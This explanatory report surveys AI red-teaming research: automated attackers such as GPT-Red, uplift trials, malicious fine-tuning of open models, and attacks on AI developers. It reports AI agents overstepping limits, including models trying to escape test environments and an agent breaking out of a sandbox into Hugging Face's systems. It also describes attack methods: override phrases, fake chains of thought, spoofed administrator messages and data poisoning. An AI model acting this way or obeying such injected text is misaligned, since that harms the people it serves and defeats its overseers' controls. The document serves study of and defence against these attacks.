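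In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. Attacks that worked on one of nine models did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each opponent. The full training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI calls the run the largest published one devoted to safety.

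The attacks grew more elaborate as training went on. Early ones simply told the target to ignore its previous instructions. Later ones included what OpenAI calls the fake chain of thought. Many models write working notes, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This attack inserts text that resembles those notes, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own reasoning. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, one of the researchers compared it to telling somebody that one plus one is three and that they have already checked.

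OpenAI tested the new attacker against GPT-5.1 by repeating a 2025 contest in which people had tried to plant instructions that would mislead AI agents. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Only part of that gap comes from the attacker's special training. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it had a single attempt, and did much better when it could try its attacks on the target first.

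OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office and texts with customers. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The successful message included made-up details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. On ten further tasks, which involved stealing data from a coding agent, an untrained GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

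### What GPT-Red changed in GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released that same month. It had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to help train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the technical paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

The researchers tested whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks unlike those it had trained on. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left whole groups of tasks out of training, including all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and as many as 89% in one. When GPT-Red replayed the 2025 contest against it, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that used fake chains of thought, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

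OpenAI uses the term "direct prompt injection" for an attack in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks of this kind worked on GPT-5.6, but a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more often. According to MIT Technology Review, more than 90% of these strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. The improvement is large by either measure, but the measured failure rate depends heavily on which attacks the test includes.

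OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 lost none of its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests, so the gains don't come from the model doing less.

GPT-5.6 trained against GPT-Red, and most of its test attacks also came from GPT-Red, so its low failure rates partly reflect that training. The attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest are more independent, and none of them worked on GPT-5.6 (the grader recorded one success, but a person found that it was a mistake). However, those attacks are also a fixed list, and they were written to beat older models. People attacking GPT-5.6 itself, knowing how OpenAI had trained it, would provide a harder test.

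### Jailbreak-Zero: searching from a policy

GPT-Red learned mostly from tasks with a definite goal, such as stealing a file. Jailbreaks are harder to define, since the forbidden behaviour may be anything from defamation to advice on weapons. The usual approach is to use a fixed list of harmful requests, and HarmBench, a common one, has 200. No list can cover every harmful request, and a developer can train a model to refuse those 200 without making it much safer.

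*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list with written policies, taking 14 from Llama Guard, a safety classifier made by Meta, where several of the researchers work. Each policy describes a class of harm, such as violent crime or breach of privacy. The attacker, the open-weight model Gemma 3, receives the text of one policy and writes thousands of prompts that might lead another model to break it. The target, usually the small model Llama 3.1 8B, answers each prompt five times. A prompt counts as a success only if Llama Guard marks all five answers as unsafe.

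The researchers score the attacker on more than its success rate:

- **Coverage** is the share of policies for which more than a tenth of the prompts succeed, once near-copies have been discarded.
- **Diversity** is the number of distinct topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts for each policy.
- **Fidelity** measures how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. It relies on *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, in this case a small one trained on real users' prompts. Fidelity is the perplexity of real prompts divided by that of the attacker's, so a score of 1 would mean that the attacker's were just as typical.

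A high success rate conflicts with diversity and natural wording. An attacker that repeats its best method succeeds often but produces little variety, and one that keeps to natural wording gives up some of its most effective phrases.

| Attacker | Coverage | Average success rate | Diversity (topics) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, but steered towards new topics and natural wording | 50% | 15.2% | 216 | 0.480 |
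| Trained for success only | 93% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success, diversity and fidelity | 86% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

The researchers paired prompts that had succeeded with prompts that had failed, and trained the attacker to write more like the successful ones. Removing near-duplicates from the pairs made the attacker's prompts more varied. To improve fidelity, the researchers added pairs in which both prompts had worked but one read more naturally. The fully trained attacker beat the untrained one on every measure, though it succeeded less often than the attacker trained for success alone. With more than about 3,000 examples per policy, the attacker became worse at policies it had not trained on, apparently because it had specialised.

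The team also tried patching the target. They trained it to refuse the attacks just found, retrained the attacker on the improved target, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the trained attacker's success rate had fallen only from 48.4% to 39.4%, and its prompts were nearly as varied as before.

With 30 prompts per request, the untrained attacker got at least one harmful answer from GPT-4o for 99.5% of the requests on the HarmBench list, and from Claude 3.5 for 96%. Both models are now old, so these figures show how strong the method was at the time, not how well current safeguards work. Even the best prompts, with a fidelity score of 0.506, were still about twice as improbable as real ones. The score also measures wording rather than intent, and a request for help with a crime can be written in ordinary English.

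### Abstractive red-teaming: searching for ordinary questions

A model may answer badly even when the user isn't attacking it, for example when someone asks for funny course names. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of this kind in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. They judged answers against a character specification, a list of principles for how an assistant should behave. The 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist," were drawn from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.

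Failures in response to ordinary questions are rare, so a fixed test of a few thousand prompts will probably miss them, but they will appear once millions of people use the product. An automated attacker that perfects one prompt can find a failure, but only with an exact wording that nobody else will ever type. The researchers instead searched for categories of question, described in plain language. For example, thousands of different questions would fit the category "The query is in English. The query asks about dogs."

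The team began with 1.4 million questions people had asked chatbots, taken from public collections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each question in ten short statements about its topic, tone, style and format. The team used these to train one model to propose realistic categories and another to write realistic questions within a category. To score a category, they put 16 of its questions to the target model and averaged a judge model's ratings of how badly each answer broke the principle.

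The team tried two search methods. The first uses reinforcement learning to improve the model that proposes categories. It leaves the model that writes the questions unchanged, so the questions remain ordinary however much the first model is trained. The second method keeps the few questions that drew the worst answers and asks a strong model what they have in common. It then tests questions that share only some of those features, to help isolate the ones responsible.

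Each search could ask the target up to 102,400 questions. Reinforcement learning and the other method both found worse categories than random sampling did, for every model and principle tested. The scoring scale has no natural units, but higher is worse. For GPT-4.1-Mini and the principle against supporting illegal behaviour, the highest score was −1.63 with random sampling, 2.13 with the other method and 2.40 with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually ended with slightly higher scores, but the other method got good results with fewer questions.

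Many of the worst categories asked for bad behaviour, so the researchers filtered those out. The remaining categories were odder. Claude Opus 4.1 often recommended serious crimes, such as staging accidents for the insurance money, when asked for short lists of business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal. Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China when asked for an essay on the Spring Festival. Llama 3.1 8B predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked for a timeline of the distant future, and Rahn and colleagues note that this was far more likely if the prompt was in Chinese and asked for a list. A human tester probably would not have tried that combination.

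The method is less informative about how often users will meet these failures, because that depends on how common each kind of question is, and the public collections may not resemble a particular product's traffic. The scores above also come from searches without the filter, so they don't show how efficiently the method finds the surprising cases. Even so, a category of failures is more useful to a developer than a single bad answer. If the pharmacy learned that its chatbot gives bad answers whenever customers ask about a missed dose of a weekly medicine, it would know what to fix and could write a hundred new questions to test the repair.

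### People and machines compared

The most careful comparison of human and machine attackers found that humans did better, the opposite of OpenAI's result. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, then compared the participants with their own search attack on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. Together, the participants broke all 29, while the search attack broke 69% with up to 800 tries at each.

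The researchers point out that counting hundreds of people as one attacker favours the people. The search attack also had only one run at each scenario. The result was closer against individuals. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios, and the best of them broke 75%, while the search attack beat the other two. Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates, which include weaker contestants, and their automated attacker was nine months newer and specially trained. The two studies are compatible, because a good machine attacker now easily beats the typical contestant, while a large crowd may still include someone who finds attacks it misses.

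The clearest advantage of AI systems is persistence. GPT-Red keeps trying variations on an attack to find the most effective one, which few people have the patience to do. Not every system is so thorough. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), which covers attacks on computer networks rather than AI models, reports that the best professionals dug deeper after finding a flaw, whereas an agent called ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. On one machine, ARTEMIS reported minor faults but missed a far more serious one that 80% of the human participants found.

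The evidence is mixed on whether automated search finds new kinds of attack. In 2025 Nasr's team saw no completely new strategy in the output of their automated search. OpenAI's researchers say that GPT-Red found the fake chain-of-thought attack without having seen it before, but MIT Technology Review learned that an outside team had devised a very similar attack around the same time, for a contest OpenAI had organised. So a machine can now find a new kind of attack, but people can do the same with far less computing power. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still describes manual work as critical for discovering new kinds of attack.

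Automated attacks cost less per attempt than human ones. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a test on the security company Dreadnode's own platform, in which an agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours while its operator only set goals and reviewed results. In the network study, one agent cost $18.21 an hour. These figures leave out the cost of the expert who must read the findings, and the largest searches are expensive. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one NVIDIA A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole area.

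Realism depends more on how a test is designed than on whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Contestants paid to break a model don't behave like customers, and an AI attacker trained only to succeed may write prompts that nobody would send. Abstractive red-teaming is arguably closer to ordinary use than either. But people know things about a situation that a simulation leaves out, and they can handle a clumsy interface. ARTEMIS, an AI agent, missed a serious flaw partly because it struggled with a graphical interface.

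### Whether machines can replace human testers

OpenAI argues that human red-teaming cannot keep up, because exercises take time to design and run, and people can't write attacks in the quantity and variety that training needs. Every new tool that a model can use also gives attackers another way in. An automated attacker should improve along with the models it is built from, and should learn more as the defenders it faces get stronger. The progress from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 is good evidence for the claim about training, because it relied on attacks that no team of people could have supplied.

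OpenAI says it will use GPT-Red alongside human and outside testers, as it did on GPT-5.6. One reason is that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn conversations, attacks hidden in images and jailbreaks. Human attackers handle multi-turn conversations easily.

OpenAI plans more training in all of these areas, so those gaps may close. A more lasting objection is that people set the limits of the search. They chose GPT-Red's goals, where it could plant text and what counted as success. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may think of situations and classes of attack that GPT-Red never considers. At the pharmacy, an automated attacker told to obtain excessive doses might run all night without anyone noticing that the records list weights in pounds, because a judge that also read the figures as kilograms would not flag the doses.

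Nasr and colleagues similarly conclude that defences must survive automated attacks, but that this is not sufficient and developers should not treat it as the target. They recommend testing whether human attackers who have full details of the defences can still get through.

Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at CSET, thinks OpenAI's self-play approach is good and human expertise will remain very important. She told MIT Technology Review that it would help to know where human testing is most needed. The studies so far suggest that people should choose the threat model, look for unfamiliar kinds of failure and check the judge, while machines do most of the rewording of attacks. OpenAI already does some of this by giving GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and having it find variations.

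## Tests that lift the usual limits on the attacker

Most of the attackers described so far could only send text to a model and read what came back. The model's owner knew about them, and at least some of the safeguards were usually working. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one escapes these restrictions. An intelligence agency that wanted to tamper with a model before its release would secretly go after the company's computers and staff.

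Testers can imitate such attackers by switching off a model's safeguards, by retraining it to be as harmful as possible, or by attacking the developer's organisation without its security staff knowing about the test. These tests all count as black-teaming in the sense used here, though the people who run or propose them rarely call them that. Biologists who measure how much a model helps a beginner call their work a randomised controlled trial, OpenAI uses the term "malicious fine-tuning", and plans for test attacks on AI companies use the term "red-teaming".

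### Switching the safeguards off

When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers can't tell whether it could have helped. It might be able to give detailed information about nerve agents or nothing useful, and the difference matters as soon as somebody finds a new jailbreak. Developers therefore also test models without their protections. The pharmacy's testers did this on a small scale when they attacked the chatbot with its filter off.

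A developer can disable the classifiers around a model or train a *helpful-only* version that answers everything. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 to stand in for what an attacker might get from the public model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. The testers don't have to find a jailbreak, and the result doesn't go out of date when the developer patches one. A model that proves dangerous in such a test needs much stronger safeguards.

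Even if an unguarded model gives good answers, a person may not be able to do harm with them. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It remained unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work, and researchers run uplift studies to try to find out.

### Measuring uplift

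Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with a model than with the other tools available. If the pharmacy's chatbot reveals a maximum dose already printed on the leaflet, the answer may break a rule but provides no uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes red-teaming for usually stopping when the harmful answer appears, without checking whether a user could act on it or whether a search engine would have done just as well.

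In an uplift study, researchers give the same task to matched groups of people, some with the model and some without. Both groups can use the internet, because real attackers can. If 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 15 of 100 with it, the uplift is five percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which they write as U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with the AI and H that of people without it. They also recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If the model alone does as well as the people using it, those people may only be passing on its answers.

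If nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. In a small trial, though, a single participant who succeeds by luck while using the model could produce the same result.

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a safer *proxy task* that needs similar skills. People who do well at the proxy may still fail at the real task, or the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how similar the tasks are, and trusting a proxy only after it has predicted performance on related tasks. They also want larger trials, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They say a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, which they illustrate with a ratio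 of 5.

#### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest published trial of beginners in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, although disabling classifiers does not by itself undo a model's refusal training.

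The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals without instructions and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

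Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. On the easiest core task, growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

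The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The AI users' confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

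The trial's results don't rule out a substantial uplift. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis, which pooled all the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since better models, more practised users or tools built around the models could change the outcome.

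#### Larger effects at a computer

Beginners gained much more from AI when they did biology on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners questions and programming problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had scores from experts working without AI on four of the sets, and the beginners with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

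The models often did better on their own than the beginners who used them, so some of the uplift may have come from beginners passing on the models' answers, with a few errors. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of beginners could therefore understate the help a more likely attacker would get.

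*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, most of which were small. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3, although it also tested a helpful-only version. In a later trial, the uplift ratios were 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 in a stricter safety category.

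A more recent trial shows how easily a small study can reassure people. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of Beam, the company's open-weight model, before its release in November. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with no laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert scored the plans, which averaged 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group.

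One Kimi user scored 56, which accounts for most of the gap. Without that person, the Kimi average would be about 1.1. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Reflection acknowledges that the study was too small for statistical significance, yet concludes that neither model gives beginners material uplift. The trial could not establish this because it had no group without AI. It compared the two models with each other and did not measure uplift over the internet. The person who scored 56 might also be the most important one in the study, since one capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster.

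### Retraining a model to do harm

An uplift study usually gives people the model as its developer trained it, but someone who has the parameters can train it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains why further training is a much bigger problem for open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model can monitor accounts, add a classifier or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this for copies that other people have downloaded, so the model's own training is the only safeguard left, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. A skilled team can then publish the altered model for people who could not have made it themselves.

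In earlier open releases, developers often estimated a model's danger by reporting how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this measures the released version, which a determined attacker would change. They therefore altered gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, themselves before the models' release in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise argues that a rigorous assessment should include the changes that a malicious party could feasibly make.

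#### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could achieve, the researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods.

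The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it, with access to a web browser, on specialist questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they used 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the solver attacks a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden code.

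Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers new abilities. They compared the altered model with three open-weight models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats.

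The biology training had a large effect. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Much of the overall improvement in biology came from removing refusals and better use of the browser. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by a single point. The altered model was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin.

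The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it rarely found anything useful on the web. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. No model, including o3, broke into any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most failures were general ones, such as mismanaging time limits or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

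Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the models might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release them.

#### How far the result can be trusted

The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because the researchers did not retrain those models in the same way. Retraining would presumably have improved them too. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk.

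The estimate of what gpt-oss could do at worst is less certain. The researchers trained the model on fairly small datasets, with no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, and gave it only simple tools. An attacker with better tools or more data might get further. The study therefore sets a minimum for the worst case, although it is titled as an estimate of the worst case.

The study also included a small test of a possible defence, which is to cut hazardous material from the training data. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological material in the first stage of gpt-oss's training. After gpt-oss and o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biological material had not been cut, received the same training to stop refusing, they did about equally well in biology. Tse and colleagues cite other studies in which models that never saw hazardous material resisted later retraining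 far better than models whose safeguards were added afterwards. Both findings can be true if half the material is enough to learn from.

#### From one study to a general rule

Tse and colleagues want to require tests like OpenAI's before any open release of a leading model. They argue that ordinary prompting can only set a lower limit on how badly a model could behave, while tampering with it gives a better idea of the upper limit. Their framework covers more kinds of tampering than OpenAI's study did, including editing parameters directly and merging models. Developers would fully release a model only if even maliciously altered versions posed an acceptable risk.

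If the risk were higher than that, they could release the model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, did this with its model GLM-5.3. Chosen security partners tested it first, other users then got access through a hosted service, and the company published the parameters last. Staged release gives the developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model.

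Tests of newer open models suggest that it is now much less reassuring for a model to be comparable to those already available. Reflection tested 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b, on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. They scored between 48.3% and 61%, all above the reference score of 31% for human experts. Beam scored highest, but Reflection rated its biological risk as "Limited" because comparable models were already available.

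Wallace and colleagues had warned about this kind of reasoning. If each developer shows only that its model is little more dangerous than the last one, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming to be the cause. Reflection's results also suggest that attackers often don't need to retrain open models. Ten of the 13 models refused at most 35.9% of a set of high-risk biology requests, while gpt-oss refused 61.3% and Beam 64.6%.

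### Attacking the company that makes the model

Even a safe model is of little use if someone can steal it or secretly alter it during training. To learn whether a company could stop that, testers have to attack the company itself. Warning its security staff can spoil the result, because people watch more closely when they expect an attack.

In June 1997, the US Department of Defense ran a no-notice exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. A team from the National Security Agency, playing hostile states, attacked military networks and simulated attacks on power grids and emergency telephone systems. Although the team had no inside information and used only publicly available tools, it gained the highest level of access to more than 36 government networks and forged emails that appeared to come from legitimate senders.

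Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe the exercise as the precedent for government-led attacks on AI companies. They credit it with directly prompting the creation of the body that eventually became US Cyber Command. An attack with ordinary tools persuaded the government more than a theoretical warning could have. Banerjee and Aarne hope that similar exercises would expose weaknesses in AI companies and create the same pressure for reform.

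#### Government-led attacks on AI companies

Banerjee and Aarne worry most about an attacker who plants a hidden behaviour in a model. For example, a coding assistant might write subtly flawed software whenever it recognised an American government project. They cite a study by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

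An attack like this has two stages, and few people are expert in both. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore test them separately. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the company's training data, computers and development systems. Specialist AI security firms would be given some of that access at the start and try to corrupt a model.

The second group would work on replicas, because corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne accept that this makes the test less realistic, and they aren't sure a replica is realistic enough. They also don't know how to test an attack on the earliest stage of training, since later training might erase the planted behaviour.

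The attackers would begin with every advantage, including full access and knowledge of the defences, and lose some of them in each later round. Each company would learn how much an attacker must know or control before its defenders fail to notice. The detailed results would be classified so that real attackers could not use them as a guide, but the companies would share anonymised lessons.

One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers that the government had designated as critical infrastructure or that held federal contracts above a certain value.

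#### Standards for the most demanding tests

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that even a company that wants a good enough test can't currently buy one. They asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would do most to improve AI security. Specifications for top-level red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

Specialists grade attackers by operational capacity (OC). The table combines Banerjee and Aarne's descriptions of the three highest grades with Gekker and colleagues' assessment of commercially available tests.

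| Grade | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Can a company buy a test that imitates it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | Leading criminal hackers, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | About 10 professionals and up to $1 million | Generally yes, though often at a high price |
| OC4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies, on routine operations | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million | In some cases |
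| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people for several years and close to $1 billion | Not fully |

No hired team can spend a billion dollars, so Gekker and colleagues propose giving testers a head start, such as an employee's login, physical access to a building, full knowledge of the system, or the network access an attacker would gain through an undiscovered flaw. The specifications would cover how many experts to use, how long they should work and what they may do, including deceiving staff and running malicious software. They would also define when the team may work without the security staff's knowledge, to test whether anyone detects it. A small group at the company would presumably still have to know about the operation, as in Bulletproof's physical tests, and written rules of engagement would set the limits.

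A hostile test is of little use if the company ignores its findings. Gekker and colleagues would set deadlines, for example two weeks to fix an urgent weakness and four weeks for a high-priority one, followed by a new attack to check the fix. They also suggest that governments run some tests themselves, because intelligence agencies know how foreign states operate.

The same agenda recommends *purple-teaming*, in which attackers and defenders work together and share what they find as they go, on the grounds that defenders learn more this way than when the two sides work separately. A cooperative exercise is better for teaching defenders to recognise an attack, while a secret one tests whether they would notice it.

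Three of the people behind the agenda, including the lead author, work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, and the paper states that its proposals could expand that market. RAND, where others work, had independent reviewers check the recommendations with this conflict of interest in mind. The conflict is a reason to examine the details, but the gap in the table is still real.

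### The arguments for and against hostile tests

The main argument for lifting the usual limits is that tests that keep them understate what a determined attacker can do. On the same questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero with the limits in place and above the expert baseline without them. The first score alone would have shown that the model was well behaved, but not what it knew. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap when attackers designed their attacks to beat particular defences.

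Some of these worst cases have already happened. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, with the refusals removed. A developer that skips this test before an open release leaves it to outsiders, who won't tell the developer what they find.

Hostile tests can also be reassuring, which makes them more useful than their critics sometimes acknowledge. OpenAI tried hard to make gpt-oss better at hacking and mostly failed. Most of the beginners in Hong and colleagues' study did not complete the core laboratory tasks, even with access to unfiltered models. Neither result rules out harm, but both are better evidence of safety than a high refusal rate.

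The simplest objection is that these tests take a lot of money, time and skilled staff. Hong and colleagues ran a staffed laboratory for eight weeks and still had too few successes for a clear answer, and newer models were out by the time they published. Malicious fine-tuning needs expensive computing and some of a company's best engineers. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat a large human trial for every new model. They suggest using ordinary benchmark scores to predict uplift and saving the trials for spot checks and models with high predicted uplift.

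The tests can also be dangerous. A thief would want a model that researchers have retrained to do harm, and a detailed account of the retraining would help anyone who wished to copy it. OpenAI kept its altered models private and described its methods only in outline. The experts who wrote the scoring guide for Reflection's trial left out several key points to keep the guide itself from becoming a source of dangerous information. A test attack on a company's live systems may cause damage even when everyone involved has good intentions.

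The most serious objection is that the worst case may never happen. A person with an unguarded model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the failures in Hong and colleagues' laboratory show how much these matter. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power, so few attackers could do it themselves. A developer that plans only for the worst case may withhold a useful model or refuse legitimate questions to prevent an unlikely harm.

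This objection is weaker for open-weight models, because once one group has done the difficult work, everyone else can download the result. The developer also can't correct a mistake after release. Retraining the model as a test before release is therefore worth the expense for any open model near the frontier. The developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards later, so unless someone steals the model, it has less need to test every form of retraining. But it still needs to know what the model can do without safeguards. Running standard tests on a helpful-only version costs far less than a laboratory trial, and the results can indicate whether a trial is worthwhile.

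Routine covert attacks on companies are harder to justify because they are expensive and few people have the skills to carry them out. They make most sense for the handful of developers whose models a foreign state might try to steal or alter. According to Gekker and colleagues, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief gets the result at once.

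## Keeping a hostile test from causing harm

The pharmacy's testers could do little damage because the staff had filled the prescription records with made-up patients. Testing on the real records would have taught them more about the system customers would use, but a single bad command could have changed somebody's medicine. Hostile tests involve the same trade-off at much higher stakes. A test that is closer to a real attack gives more useful results, but a mistake can then do more of the harm that a real attack would.

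Tests of hacking ability have become more realistic because models became too capable for the old ones. David Slater, a co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's AI agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He wants tests on systems like those companies run, because staged puzzles reveal little about what a model could do to a real system. He also says models keep trying to escape the closed environments where they are tested.

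Testers usually switch off some of the model's safeguards. In 2026, AI agents running without those safeguards attacked real organisations during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, described a break-in that an AI system had carried out by itself over a weekend. The AI system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys) that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed any of OpenAI's data.

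On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test called ExploitGym. Each of the test's 898 tasks requires a model to exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden code. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and left out the classifiers that protect the public versions. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment, with no direct access to the internet.

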